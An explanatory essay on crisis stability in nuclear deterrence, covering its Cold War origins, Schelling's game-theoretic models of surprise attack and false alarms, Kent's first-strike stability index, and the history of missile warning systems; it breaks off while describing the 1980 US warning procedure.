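# Crisis stability in nuclear deterrence and how information technology has affected it

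## What is crisis stability, and why does information matter to it?

Crisis stability is the condition in which neither side in a crisis has, or thinks it has, a reason to use nuclear weapons first for fear of being struck first. American strategists worked out the idea in the 1950s as part of the theory of nuclear deterrence. Crisis stability can fail even when neither government wants a nuclear war, because each knows that whoever fires first may destroy many of the other's weapons on the ground. Each watches for signs of attack and takes precautions, which the other may read as preparations for an attack. A government that comes to believe an attack is imminent may then decide that firing first is the lesser evil. That belief depends on radars, satellites, computers and messages, so faulty reports can undermine crisis stability as much as vulnerable missiles can.

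Deterrence means dissuading an enemy from attacking by threatening a response whose harm would outweigh anything the attack could gain. Nuclear powers threaten to retaliate, and the threat is credible only if enough of their weapons would survive a first strike (the opening nuclear attack) to carry out a second strike (the response). A state that can do this has second-strike capability. The main threat to that capability is counterforce, which means attacking the enemy's nuclear forces and their command rather than its cities. Both sides' long-range missiles are either ICBMs, launched from land, or SLBMs, launched from submarines.

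Weapons that survive an attack are useless without orders to fire them. Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, is the people, sensors, computers and links that a state uses to warn its nuclear forces and give them orders. Decapitation is an attack meant to destroy the leaders or links needed to order retaliation. Strategic warning is intelligence that an enemy is preparing to attack, while tactical warning is evidence from sensors that an attack is under way. A false alarm is a warning of attack when there is none, and the opposite error is a missed attack. A state that fears losing its missiles on the ground may plan to launch on warning, which means firing after sensors report an attack but before the warheads land. Pre-emption means firing before the enemy has launched anything, because it seems about to attack.

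### From vulnerable bombers to a theory

In the early 1950s, the United States could deliver atomic weapons only by aircraft. The Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers, planned to send them in a crisis to overseas bases, where crews would refuel and load bombs. Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation working for the air force, examined those bases and found the aircraft parked close together, near their fuel and within Soviet reach, so preparing the force for use made it a better target. *Strategic Stability* (Colby and Gerson, 2013) recounts his calculation that 120 bombs of 40 kilotons each could destroy 75 to 85 percent of the B-47 bombers sent overseas for war.

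Protecting the bombers would take years. Until then, President Eisenhower's war plans relied on striking Soviet nuclear forces first, as soon as a major war looked certain. Eisenhower reasoned that he could recall bombers already in the air, but if the force "stayed on the ground it might never get off". Two committees pressed for better protection and earlier warning. In 1955, James Killian's committee called for a radar line 500 to 700 nautical miles beyond the American borders. In 1957, Rowan Gaither's committee called for perhaps 500 bombers that could take off within the time that tactical warning allowed.

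The navy promoted a different remedy, missile submarines that an enemy could not find. Admiral Arleigh Burke, its chief, described leaders who receive signs of an attack but cannot be sure of them. If they wait, they may lose their missiles, and if they launch on false information, they will have started the war themselves. Forces safe from surprise, he argued, would "gain time to think in periods of tension". Burke was competing with the air force for money, but that does not make his description of the dilemma wrong.

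Soviet officials saw a similar danger. In April 1958 the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, protested against flights of armed American bombers over the Arctic. He pointed out that meteors and electronic disturbances produced images on Soviet radars too. If Soviet bombers also took off on such evidence, the two fleets would meet and each would conclude that the other was attacking. Wohlstetter (1958), in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, replied that the charge rested on an inaccurate press report and that such flights had taken place only in planned exercises. He still thought it a great mistake to dismiss the Soviet complaint as propaganda, because shorter decision times and more frequent alarms were raising the risk of accident.

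That November, experts from five Western and five Eastern states met in Geneva to discuss how to prevent surprise attack. The Americans wanted a technical study of inspection. The Soviet delegation replied that inspection could at best warn of an attack, and asked for a one-third cut in foreign troops in Europe and a ban on nuclear weapons in Germany. The conference closed on 18 December without an agreement. The preparatory work had more effect than the conference itself. Before the meeting, an American working group concluded that stability depended heavily on how vulnerable a country's own retaliatory forces were, as well as on watching and limiting the enemy's forces, and a draft of Wohlstetter's essay circulated among the Western participants.

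Wohlstetter argued in the essay that a country deters an enemy by being able to strike second, rather than by matching the enemy's weapons. He was disputing the common belief that two nuclear arsenals automatically cancel each other out. A retaliatory force must operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, receive the decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory, penetrate the defences there and destroy its targets despite shelters. He expected submarines and airborne bombers, which were good at surviving, to have severe trouble receiving the order, since an enemy could jam long-distance radio or destroy communication centres. He added that if each side could wipe out the other's forces by shooting first, delay would be the most dangerous choice, as in a gun duel in a Western.

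Thomas Schelling, a Harvard economist who also worked with RAND, built a theory on that observation. The word "stable" came from physics, where a stable equilibrium is one that recovers from a disturbance. Schelling argued that two equal forces are stable only if neither can destroy the other's ability to retaliate by firing first. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) examined whether each side's fear of the other's fear could multiply a small initial probability of attack, even between rational players. The theory implied that Washington should want Soviet leaders to trust their own ability to retaliate, and that a missile able to hit only cities was safer to own than one accurate enough to hit other missiles.

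All this assumed that Soviet leaders reasoned as Americans did, and Colby and Gerson stress that there was little evidence for this. Later research gives the assumption some support. Acton (2013), in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, reports that Soviet war plans in the 1960s relied exclusively on pre-empting an American attack, partly because Soviet leaders were convinced that the United States also meant to pre-empt.

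### How narrow should the definition be?

Acton, a nuclear policy scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, favours the narrow definition given at the start of this section. Officials more often use the looser phrase "strategic stability". Edward Warner, who represented the US defence secretary at the New START arms talks, distinguished three senses of that phrase. The narrowest is the absence of incentives to use nuclear weapons first or to build up nuclear forces. A broader sense is the absence of armed conflict between nuclear-armed states, and the broadest is a world in which states have peaceful and harmonious relations.

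Acton's definition of crisis stability is narrower than any of these because it counts only first use motivated by fear of the enemy's first use. If a country losing a conventional war fired a nuclear weapon to halt an invading army, he would not count that as crisis instability. He makes this distinction because the remedies differ. A government that fears a first strike needs safer forces, hardened command, better warning and ways to talk to its enemy, while one that is losing a conventional war may need a stronger army. Reducing fear of a first strike can also conflict with deterring aggression, since some American strategists want adversaries to fear a disarming strike, believing that this deters them from starting a conflict.

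First-strike stability is a narrower condition still, and concerns only the forces themselves. It holds when their numbers, accuracy and protection give neither side an advantage from striking first. Crisis stability requires it, because leaders who know that striking first brings an advantage will feel pressure to fire whenever war seems close. But it does not guarantee crisis stability. Even if two countries each have ample missiles safely at sea, a leader may believe a false report that the submarines are lost, or mistake an enemy's defensive alert for preparations to launch. Acton names emotion, bad advice, misperception and poor communication among the factors that Cold War models of nuclear exchanges omitted, partly because analysts could not quantify them.

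Those models also dealt mainly with one response to fear, a massive strike meant to limit damage by destroying the enemy's arsenal. Acton thinks a frightened government is more likely to use a few weapons to scare its opponent into backing down. He judges that only Russia comes close to having the means to attempt a massive strike of this kind against the United States.

### Incentives and control

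Leaders can also lose control of a crisis in which neither side wants to fire first. Nuclear crises therefore differ both in how strong the incentives are to use nuclear weapons first and in how much control leaders have over escalation.

The incentive to use nuclear weapons first is strong when one side's arsenal is much weaker than the other's. The weaker side may fear losing its weapons if it does not use them, and the stronger side may hope to destroy them all. The incentive is also strong when a state plans to answer a conventional invasion with nuclear weapons, a case that Acton's definition excludes. These incentives affect behaviour only if leaders perceive them.

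A crisis is controllable when leaders deliberately choose each step of escalation, even if the last step is nuclear. Firm central command, limits that both sides understand, and reliable communication between them increase controllability. Conventional operations that threaten nuclear forces or their command posts reduce it. Combining the two variables gives four types of crisis.

| Type of crisis | First-use incentives | Control | Main nuclear danger | Example |
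|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability-instability | Weak | High | Low; conventional fighting is the likelier outcome | India and China at Doklam, 2017 |
| Staircase | Strong | High | A deliberate decision to use nuclear weapons | India and Pakistan at Kargil, 1999 |
| Brinkmanship | Weak | Low | Escalation that nobody chose | Cuba, 1962 |
| Firestorm | Strong | Low | Both deliberate use and uncontrolled escalation | A possible US–North Korean crisis |

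During the Kargil war in Kashmir, Pakistan had made clear that it might respond with nuclear weapons if Indian forces crossed the line dividing the territory. India accepted heavier casualties to keep its forces on its own side. During the Cuban missile crisis, a local Soviet officer shot down an American U-2 reconnaissance aircraft against Moscow's wishes. Jervis writes in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* that this incident convinced President Kennedy the confrontation was too dangerous to continue.

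The types are simplifications, and the variables affect each other. A government afraid of losing its weapons may give field commanders authority to fire them, which makes the force harder to disarm and the crisis harder to control.

### Is the concept useful?

In 1988 Stephen Prowse and Albert Wohlstetter, a founder of the concept of strategic stability, rejected it because they thought it treated a mistaken fear of attack as the main reason one country attacks another. Yost (2011) used later evidence about Soviet decisions to argue that proponents of the American models of crisis stability and first-strike stability had overestimated the models' usefulness. Soviet leaders appear to have rejected mutual vulnerability as a goal, and they kept building weapons long after they had a credible second-strike capability.

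The political scientist Jervis had already answered the charge about motives in 1991. Arms controllers claimed that vulnerable weapons could turn an existing political conflict into a nuclear war, not that they would cause a war between countries with no quarrel. Nobody worried about the vulnerability of British forces to an American attack.

He nevertheless found the focus on weapons "excessively mechanistic". He observed that it is hard to name a war that both sides would have wanted to call off immediately after it started. The standard analysis also compares striking first with striking second but leaves out the value of doing neither. A government content with its prospects may hold back even when striking first offers a large advantage, while a government that expects steady decline may attack for a small advantage. This omission is serious because the same missiles and the same warning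 could lead one government to show restraint and another to attack.

Acton draws the opposite conclusion from Yost's evidence about the Soviet Union. If Moscow planned to fight a nuclear war and assumed that Washington did too, Soviet leaders who were convinced that an American strike was coming might well have tried to strike first. That made it even more important for them to believe that the Americans saw nothing to gain by striking. Continued weapons building does not refute the concept of crisis stability either, since states acquire weapons for many reasons besides fear of a first strike.

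No state has used nuclear weapons because it expected an imminent nuclear attack, so the central prediction has never been tested directly. But governments have alerted and dispersed their forces because they feared an attack. China's defence minister, Lin Biao, put the country's nuclear forces on alert in October 1969, expecting a Soviet attack. In August 1978 two Soviet missile submarines came unusually close to the American east coast, and the United States raised the alert level at five bomber bases and then dispersed aircraft from them. These episodes support the early links in Schelling's chain, from vulnerability to fear and from fear to precaution, but they provide little evidence of how often a government would go on to fire.

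Strategists also disagree about whether stability is always desirable. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* contrasts Schelling's work on arms control with the memorandum he sent Kennedy during the Berlin crisis of July 1961. In it he recommended being ready to use nuclear weapons to signal resolve, including in a demonstration strike on Soviet territory. Paul Nitze, a senior Pentagon official, saw that the other side might answer three weapons with six, until somebody decided to exploit the advantage of a full first strike. The United States wanted to protect distant allies by threatening escalation, and a perfectly safe nuclear balance would have made that threat harder to believe. Jervis warned more generally that too much stability could make the world safe for coercion, though he doubted that arms control would ever succeed so well.

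Governments have also used the concept to bargain for advantage. According to *Negotiating Primacy* (2025), the United States used it in the START arms talks to shift the nuclear balance in its favour, and the 1991 treaty reflected Washington's version of stability rather than a compromise with Moscow's. An official who calls a weapon "destabilising" may therefore be describing a real danger, seeking an advantage, or both.

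These criticisms weaken the narrow concept less than the broad one. Analysts can still use the narrow concept to assess whether a particular missile, sensor or procedure adds to the pressure to fire first. It cannot explain why crises begin, or show how the danger from that pressure compares with the danger of plain aggression.

### Where information technology comes in

Acton's remedies for that pressure include early warning, hardened command and crisis communication, all of which depend on information systems. These systems affect crisis stability in five main ways, each of which can strengthen or weaken it.

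- Time to decide. Earlier detection gives leaders longer to think, while faster weapons take the time away. Procedures matter too. Under the bomber procedure that Wohlstetter defended, aircraft could take off on an uncertain warning but turned back unless they received an order to continue, so a failed radio could not send them on to war. A missile offers no such pause after launch.
- Confidence in warning. Sensitive equipment misses fewer attacks but may raise more false alarms. One safeguard is dual phenomenology, the rule that two kinds of sensor using different physical signals, such as infrared and radar, should agree before anyone believes a warning. Leaders who distrust their sensors may also act on other evidence, including guesses about the enemy's intentions.
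- Communication with the enemy. A government can explain an accident or state the limits of an operation, provided that the message arrives and the other side believes it. The same channel can carry threats and deception.
- Survival of command. If a few strikes could cut leaders off from their forces, the enemy has a reason to strike early and the leaders have a reason to fire before the links fail. Jervis thought that designers could reduce this vulnerability but never eliminate it, which is why he expected a first strike to retain some advantage in a purely counterforce war.
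- Ability to find targets. Surveillance can show that no attack is coming, and it can show where to aim. In 1955 Eisenhower proposed "Open Skies", under which each superpower would let the other photograph its territory from the air. The Soviet government refused, arguing that either side could use the pictures to prepare a surprise attack.

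## Can a warning system make war more likely?

A warning system can make war more likely if its owner retaliates after a false alarm. The other side may also strike early because it fears such a mistake. But a sensitive system misses fewer attacks, which makes a surprise attack less tempting. Economists and military analysts have used mathematical models of these opposing effects to calculate how likely an attack must seem before striking first looks better than waiting.

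Chapter 9 of Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), a reprint of the 1958 essay on surprise attack, presents two such models. It begins with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot for fear that the other will, and each knows that the other has the same fear.

Schelling first tried to model these mutual fears as an endless series of probabilities: the chance that the burglar wants to shoot, the chance that the burglar thinks the householder wants to shoot, and so on. He gave this up because nothing linked one probability to the next, so a player would have to guess each one separately. He needed a few starting numbers from which the players could work out the rest.

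### A game without a warning system

In Schelling's first model, two sides choose at the same moment whether to attack or wait. The table gives one side's payoffs, and the other side's are the mirror image.

| | The other side waits | The other side attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Wait** | 1 | −0.5 |
| **Attack** | 0.5 | 0 |

In Schelling's model, peace is the best outcome for both sides, and he assumed that rational sides that saw this would choose it. He then gave each side some chance of attacking even after deciding to wait, whether through irrationality, an accident or a hidden preference for war. He assumed that both sides know these chances exactly.

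Suppose the chance is 0.2 on each side. If both decide to wait, the probability that neither attacks is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Each side is as likely to carry out a surprise attack as to suffer one, so those gains and losses cancel, and waiting is worth 0.64. Deciding to attack gives a side a 0.8 chance of catching the other waiting, which is worth 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40, so both sides wait.

If the chance is 0.8 on each side, waiting is worth 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 and attacking is worth 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. So both attack, and both end up with 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both finish worse off than if they could have enforced an agreement to wait.

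A side switches from waiting to attacking at a threshold. Let *h* be both the gain from a successful surprise attack and the loss from suffering one, and let *p* be the chance that the other side attacks.

- Attacking is worth (1 − *p*)*h*, because it gains *h* if the other side is waiting and nothing otherwise.
- Waiting is worth (1 − *p*) − *ph*, because it brings peace if the other side waits and a loss of *h* otherwise.

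Waiting is better when (1 − *p*) − *ph* > (1 − *p*)*h*. The *ph* terms cancel, which leaves *p* < 1 − *h*. With *h* at 0.5, a side should wait as long as it thinks an attack less likely than not. If surprise were worth 0.9, nearly as much as peace, any chance of attack above 10 percent would make striking first the better choice. A side's own chance of irrational attack does not affect the threshold, because it changes how often the side carries out its choice but not which choice is better.

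A war can start even if only one side is likely to attack irrationally. Suppose one side has a 0.8 chance of attacking irrationally and the other has a 0.2 chance. The steadier side's payoff is −0.14 if it waits and 0.10 if it attacks, so it attacks. The erratic side would otherwise prefer to wait, but it can work out that its opponent will attack, so it attacks too.

Schelling had expected the two fears to increase each other, but they did not. Either the starting chances give at least one player a reason to attack at once, or neither attacks deliberately. The result was the same when the players moved in turn. This is because each player knows exactly how dangerous the other is, so once both have taken those dangers into account, they have nothing further to suspect.

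The model also shows that a side can gain by giving up its ability to surprise the enemy. Suppose the steadier side has a 0.2 chance of irrational attack and the other 0.6. The steadier side prefers to attack, its opponent knows this, and both get a payoff of 0. If the steadier side's forces could not achieve surprise, it would wait, its opponent would wait too, and its payoff would rise to 0.08. Schelling concluded that a government might do well to visibly reduce its own capacity for surprise, or even to pay to improve the enemy's alert system. He compared this to two distrustful partners who each keep a padlock on a shared vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it, because otherwise they cannot do business.

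### Adding an imperfect warning system

Schelling could derive a spiral of fear by assuming that people shoot out of nervousness, since one person's fright makes an accidental shot more likely, which frightens the other. But a rational government either decides to attack or does not, and it was hard to see why it would decide to attack "somewhat more probably".

An imperfect warning system can make war more likely. Its operators may mistake an attacking aircraft for a seagull and do nothing, or mistake a seagull for an aircraft and retaliate by mistake. Better equipment can reduce both errors. With any given equipment, though, a government that requires less evidence before it responds will miss fewer attacks but respond to more false alarms. A frightened government can therefore become more likely to attack, without ever deciding to, by requiring less evidence.

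Schelling called the system's reliability *R*, the probability that it identifies a real attack in time to prevent surprise. *B* is the probability of a false alarm that provokes an attack, and it rises as *R* rises. A surprise attack now succeeds only if the victim's warning fails, so its expected gain falls from *h* to (1 − *R*)*h*. If the two sides have equal systems, the threshold becomes

*p* < 1 − (1 − *R*)*h*.

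With *h* at 0.5 and *R* at 0.8, a side should wait unless it puts the chance of attack above 0.9, compared with 0.5 without a warning system. But *p* now also includes attacks triggered by false alarms. If *a* is the basic chance of irrational attack, then *p* = *a* + *B* − *aB*. A warning system therefore makes a deliberate surprise attack less attractive but a mistaken attack more likely.

An example with invented numbers shows why both sides may still buy too much of it. Let *a* be 0.1 and *h* be 0.5 on each side, and suppose each can install a system with *R* = 0.8 and *B* = 0.02. The table shows what one side can expect.

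| | The other side has no system | The other side has a system |
|---|---|---|
| **No system** | 0.810 | 0.750 |
| **System** | 0.838 | 0.778 |

Each side does better with a warning system, whether or not the other has one. Yet when both install one, each gets a payoff of 0.778, compared with 0.810 if neither had one. A system protects its owner against surprise, but much of the harm from its false alarms falls on the other side. Economists call this kind of harm a negative externality.

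Schelling found that, in general, two identical sides that must have identical warning systems do best with no possibility of false alarm, even if this means having no warning at all. This holds only if the basic chance of attack is low enough for both sides to wait without warning. If a successful surprise attack were worth more than peace, some warning would be necessary to keep either side from attacking. And if one side is much more prone to irrational attack than the other, the steadier side may prefer that both have some warning.

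Technical improvements can also do harm. Suppose an older version of the system in the example had a false-alarm chance of 0.15. A side that installed it alone would get 0.787, less than the 0.810 available without it, so neither side would install it. If engineers then cut the false-alarm chance to 0.02, both sides install the system, and both drop from 0.810 to 0.778. Schelling called such innovations "perverse" because they produce fewer false alarms at a given reliability but lead governments to choose settings that produce more false alarms overall.

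Whether fear keeps growing depends on how strongly each side reacts. Suppose each side raises its false-alarm chance by half a percentage point whenever the other raises its own by one point. If one side starts with a rise of one point, its total rise settles at about 1.33 points. If each side instead answered any rise with a larger one, the rises would keep growing. Wilson (2019), in *Keynes Goes Nuclear*, traces this method to Schelling's training as a macroeconomist, when he modelled how national income and spending adjust to each other. In the model, each side observes the other's current settings and assumes they will stay fixed, although they keep changing. Schelling also considered sides that know each other's equipment but cannot see the settings, and found that they could arrive at the same balance.

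That secrecy makes an agreement hard to enforce. Although a government can inspect a radar, it cannot check how long an enemy commander will wait to confirm a warning, so it may have no proof that the enemy has broken the agreement until war begins. Schelling therefore preferred measures that both sides could observe, such as better equipment and forces less suited to surprise attack. A country that must guard against several enemies also has less reason to reduce its warning system's sensitivity for the sake of one.

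### How much should leaders believe one alarm?

Schelling's second model turns a false alarm directly into an attack. In practice, leaders can ask how likely it is that the alarm is real. The answer depends on how accurate the system is and on how likely an attack seemed before the alarm sounded, which statisticians call the prior probability. Bayes' rule combines them:

chance that the alarm is real = (prior × detection rate) ÷ [(prior × detection rate) + ((1 − prior) × false-alarm rate)]

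A hypothetical warning system detects 99 percent of attacks and has a 0.1 percent chance of a false alarm on a day without an attack. If the chance of an attack on a given day in calm times is one in a million, a million such days would produce about one real alarm and a thousand false ones. Any single alarm would therefore have only about a 0.1 percent chance of being real.

Suppose that in a severe crisis the prior probability of an attack on any given day is 1 percent. Over 10,000 such days, the same equipment would produce 99 real alarms and about 10 false ones, so an alarm would have a 91 percent chance of being real.

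| Prior chance of attack | After one alarm | After alarms from two independent sensors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 0.1% | about 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 50% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 91% | 99.99% |

With *h* at 0.5 in Schelling's first game, a side attacks when it thinks an enemy attack is more likely than not. One alarm from this system takes a government past that point if its prior estimate of the chance of an attack was even slightly above one in a thousand. An alarm can therefore be dangerous even when leaders had thought war very unlikely.

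The last column shows the value of dual phenomenology, the two-sensor rule. In calm times, the rule would prevent almost all false alarms, but leaders would be only about half convinced of an attack even when both sensors agreed. In a crisis, they would be almost certain. The rule also raises the chance of missing an attack from 1 percent to about 2 percent, because both sensors must detect it. The calculation assumes that the sensors fail independently. If a single fault can trigger both, the second alarm adds little evidence.

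A government that fears an attack may make its alarms less informative just when it is most inclined to believe them. Suppose that during a crisis it adjusts its warning system to catch 99.9 percent of attacks and accepts a 1 percent daily chance of a false alarm. If the chance of an attack that day is also about 1 percent, an alarm has only a 50 percent chance of being real. Leaders would need to trust alarms less after the change, which would be hard because they made it expecting an attack.

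The absence of an alarm is also evidence. With the original settings, a day without an alarm reduces the estimated chance that an attack is under way from 1 percent to about 0.01 percent. A reliable system can therefore calm leaders as well as frighten them, provided they believe it would have detected an attack.

The chance of a false alarm grows over time. A 0.1 percent daily chance amounts to about a 31 percent chance of at least one in a year. Schelling noted that reliability concerns each incoming attack, while false alarms accrue over time, and he simplified the model by fixing the period. Even a tiny daily rate may guarantee an eventual false alarm, though most would come in calm periods if crises are rare.

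Each side's precautions also affect how likely the other side thinks an attack is. In April 1958, the head of the Strategic Air Command briefed American officials on the turn-back procedure for its bombers. According to Wilson, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles asked whether Soviet leaders, unsure if such flights were a real attack, might launch their own weapons. A safeguard against American false alarms could thus make Soviet leaders think an attack was more likely.

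### Measuring the advantage of striking first

Schelling used a single number, *h*, for the gain from surprise. For actual nuclear forces, that gain depends on how many weapons the attacker can destroy and how much damage the survivors can do. Glenn Kent, a retired American air force general, tried to calculate it for the United States and the Soviet Union, as he describes in his memoir *Thinking About America's Defense* (RAND, 2008). Kent objected that deterrence calculations usually compared the outcome of a Soviet first strike with peace. In a crisis, Soviet leaders might compare it with the outcome of waiting and suffering an American first strike.

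In 1989, Kent and David Thaler, a research assistant at RAND, defined the cost of a nuclear war to one side as

*C* = *D*(own) + 0.3 × [1 − *D*(enemy)].

Here *D* is the share of a country's valued assets, including its population, war industries and leadership, that the war destroys. The second term counts undamaged enemy assets as a cost, but gives them less weight because each side cares more about its own losses. If both countries lose 70 percent, the cost to each is 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.79. The cost is normally positive even for the victor.

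The index of first-strike stability multiplies two ratios:

(US cost of striking first ÷ US cost of striking second) × (Soviet cost of striking first ÷ Soviet cost of striking second)

The index is 1 when neither side can reduce its cost by striking first, and near 0 when at least one side can reduce its cost greatly. Suppose whoever strikes first loses 50 percent of its assets and destroys 90 percent of the enemy's. The first striker's cost is 0.53, and the other side's is 1.05. The ratio of these costs is 0.50 for each side, and the index is 0.25. If better protection for the missiles raises the first striker's losses to 85 percent, the ratio rises to 0.93 and the index to 0.87.

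The ratios can also be read as thresholds. Kent calculated the expected cost of waiting by multiplying the cost of going second by the probability of an enemy strike, so striking first has the lower expected cost only when that probability exceeds the ratio. In the example, leaders would need to be just over 50 percent sure of an attack if their missiles were vulnerable, and 93 percent sure if the missiles were protected. An alarm that is 91 percent likely to be real would therefore justify a strike only if the missiles were vulnerable. Protecting the missiles makes a false alarm less dangerous even if the warning system stays the same.

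Kent's group found that American and Soviet forces in the 1980s were fairly stable by this measure, because enough weapons on each side would survive a first strike. *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988) reported that merely cutting the number of weapons would do little for stability and might reduce it, because the types of weapon and their basing mattered more than the total. For instance, cutting the number of missile submarines without keeping a larger share of them at sea would remove some of the weapons most likely to survive. The group also found that some cheating on arms control agreements could help stability, if each side knew that the other had hidden weapons but not where they were.

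Kent and Thaler (1990), in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, concluded that nationwide missile defences would generally erode first-strike stability, although a small system against accidental launches or third countries might not. In one of Kent's hypothetical cases, each side can intercept 3,800 warheads. If the Soviet Union strikes first, only 3,800 American warheads are left to retaliate, and the Soviet defences stop them all. If the United States strikes first, 3,200 Soviet warheads still get through. Soviet leaders could therefore protect their country from missiles only by attacking first. An official of the American missile defence programme told Kent, "This is where we want to be," while pointing to the area of lowest stability on a chart of the index that Kent had shown him.

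Kent used the index to compare sets of forces and did not treat its absolute value as meaningful. The index depends on judgements about what each country values and how much it wants to harm the other. Multiplying the ratios can also hide which side is under pressure. Ratios of 0.40 and 1 give the same index as two ratios of about 0.63, but in the first case only one government is under pressure.

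The index also treats the forces and the results of each attack as known. Kent deliberately left out stress, faulty information and misjudged intentions, much the same factors Acton found missing from other Cold War models. Sending submarines to sea and readying bombers improves the index because more weapons would survive, and Kent recommended that leaders regard such steps early in a crisis as stabilising. But the index does not measure how the alert will look to the other side, which worried Dulles.

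### When a first-strike advantage does not lead to war

Even a large advantage from striking first gives a state no reason to strike unless war seems likely enough. Powell (1989), in *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age*, used this point to argue that strategists had focused too narrowly on this advantage, which is only one of several factors that combine to determine stability. Powell identified four general conditions that together ensure that neither side launches a nuclear attack, even though both would rather strike first than second.

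In *Stability and the lack of control*, a chapter of a book on deterrence theory, Powell described a large class of games in which the probability of a general nuclear exchange is zero despite significant first-strike advantages. He then considered more than two nuclear superpowers. With *M* superpowers, a crisis is completely stable if leaders would strike first only when they thought the probability of war exceeded (*M* − 1)/*M*. This threshold is two-thirds for three superpowers and 80 percent for five.

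Arithmetic suggests why the number of nuclear powers matters. Only one country can strike first. Two governments that share the same estimates cannot both think the other is more than 50 percent likely to do so, because the two chances would add up to more than 100 percent. At least one government will therefore not be afraid enough to strike. The other can work this out, so it has nothing to fear either. With three powers, each worries about two others, and all three could think there is up to a two-thirds chance that another will strike first.

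This argument requires shared estimates. More generally, an equilibrium in game theory requires each player's expectations to match what the others do. Warning systems can make those expectations wrong. If two governments each receive their own false alarm, each can be 90 percent sure that the other is attacking. Neither can correct for the other's alarm because neither can see it.

Uncertainty can also restrain governments. *Analysis of Decisions in Multilateral Engagements* (Canavan, 2001) models a crisis between two equal sides. Each knows the other's forces and costs and the odds of getting to strike first, but not which side will get that chance. In one example, the cost to a side is 0.33 if it strikes first, 0.74 if it strikes second and 0.38 if it stays out. A side that was sure of going first would want to fight. At even odds, its expected cost from fighting is about 0.54, so it stays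 out. Fighting becomes the better choice only when the side is more than 88 percent sure of going first. Surveillance that gave one side that much confidence could therefore remove the restraint.

Canavan's result depends on an odd feature of the cost formula, which counts each side's failure to damage the other as a loss. This gives staying out a cost of 0.38. If that cost were zero, neither side would start a war merely because it had the first shot. The model therefore fits governments that strongly want to harm each other better than it fits governments that want to avoid war but are afraid.

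Frightened leaders may not reason as any of these models require. RAND researcher Davis (1989) argued in *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking* that analysts gave too much prominence to calculations about weapons. He wrote imaginary accounts of how leaders might come to launch a first strike and compared them with research on errors in human judgement. Most of the accounts involved desperation and fatalism. Leaders might conclude that total war was inevitable, or that the enemy was almost certain to strike if they did not. They might also ignore small probabilities, attribute pure malice to the opponent, or reject new information that did not fit what they already believed.

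In terms of Bayes' rule, such a leader has raised the prior close to 100 percent without good evidence, and even a warning system that shows no attack may not lower it. Davis acknowledged that nobody could test models of these decisions against real cases. He also expected staff routines and political leaders' scepticism about technical military calculations to prevent many rash judgements. He suggested that staffs identify the most dangerous ideas in advance and prepare information displays to counter them during a crisis. He wanted staffs to keep reminding leaders, for example, that even a successful first strike would not save their country from destruction.

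## How do warning systems work, and how many minutes do they leave?

The models of Schelling and Kent leave out time limits. A real government has to detect the missiles, check the report, decide what to do, and get an order to its crews before the first warheads land. An ICBM takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and an SLBM fired from just off the American coast can arrive within 10 minutes. To gain time, engineers worked on detecting launches sooner and passing on the reports faster.

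### How warning time shrank

Radar stations send out radio pulses and measure the echoes. The pulses travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the earth hides anything below the horizon, and early warning of bombers required stations far to the north. In the 1950s the United States and Canada built more than 400 radar stations, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch* (1985). The northernmost chain, the Distant Early Warning (DEW) Line, ran across Arctic Alaska, Canada and Greenland. A jet bomber flying at 450 knots would need more than two and a half hours to cover the roughly 1,200 nautical miles from Canada's Arctic coast to the American border. From 1958 the computers of the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment (SAGE) combined reports from many radars into one picture and helped direct interceptor aircraft. SAGE reduced the time officers spent working out what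 the radars had detected, although it did not give them earlier warning.

An ICBM covers the same route in half an hour. In the early 1960s the United States deployed the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS), with large radars in Greenland, Alaska and England. It gave about 15 minutes' warning, because a radar cannot detect a missile until it rises above the horizon. The National Security Archive (2019), a research group that publishes declassified records, calls this hardly enough time for leaders to assess the situation, decide and send an order. But in 1961 Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, told a senator that 15 minutes was enough to hold an emergency conference with the president, send the order, and launch all the bombers on alert and some of the missiles.

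Infrared satellites extended warning from about half of a missile's flight to nearly all of it, because they can detect the intense infrared radiation from a burning rocket motor soon after launch. In 1962 McNamara refused to deploy the air force's first design, MIDAS. He thought that it cost too much, that it duplicated other systems, and that hardened missile silos made early warning less important. Its successor, the Defense Support Program, entered service in the early 1970s and provided nearly 30 minutes' warning of an ICBM attack. These satellites can follow a missile only while its motor burns, in the first minutes of flight. Radars then track the coasting warheads, and computers predict where they will land.

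Missile submarines cancelled much of this gain because their missiles had a flight time of only 10 minutes. Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became defence secretary, gave that figure in *The Command and Control of Nuclear War* (1985). He pointed out that the president's airborne command post needed several of those minutes to board its crew, start its engines and take off.

| System | In service from | What it detects | Approximate warning |
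|---|---|---|---|
| DEW Line | 1957 | Echoes from aircraft | Hours, for bombers |
| BMEWS | Early 1960s | Echoes from missiles in flight | 15 minutes, for ICBMs |
| Defense Support Program satellites | Early 1970s | Infrared from burning motors | Nearly 30 minutes for ICBMs, under 10 for SLBMs fired close to the coast |
| Pave Paws radars | About 1980 | Echoes from SLBMs | Under 10 minutes for SLBMs fired close to the coast |

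Carter noted that a government could do little for its population in either 10 or 30 minutes. Warning mainly helps the nuclear forces. Bombers and airborne command posts need it to escape from their bases, and the president needs to know the attack's size to choose a response. Submarines hidden at sea can do without warning and wait for orders.

### From detection to launch

Senators Hart and Goldwater described the American warning procedure as of 1980 in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation’s Missile Attack Warning System*. It involved four command posts, which were those of NORAD (the joint American and Canadian command responsible for warning) and the Strategic Air Command, the Pentagon's command centre, and the Pentagon's alternate centre in Maryland.

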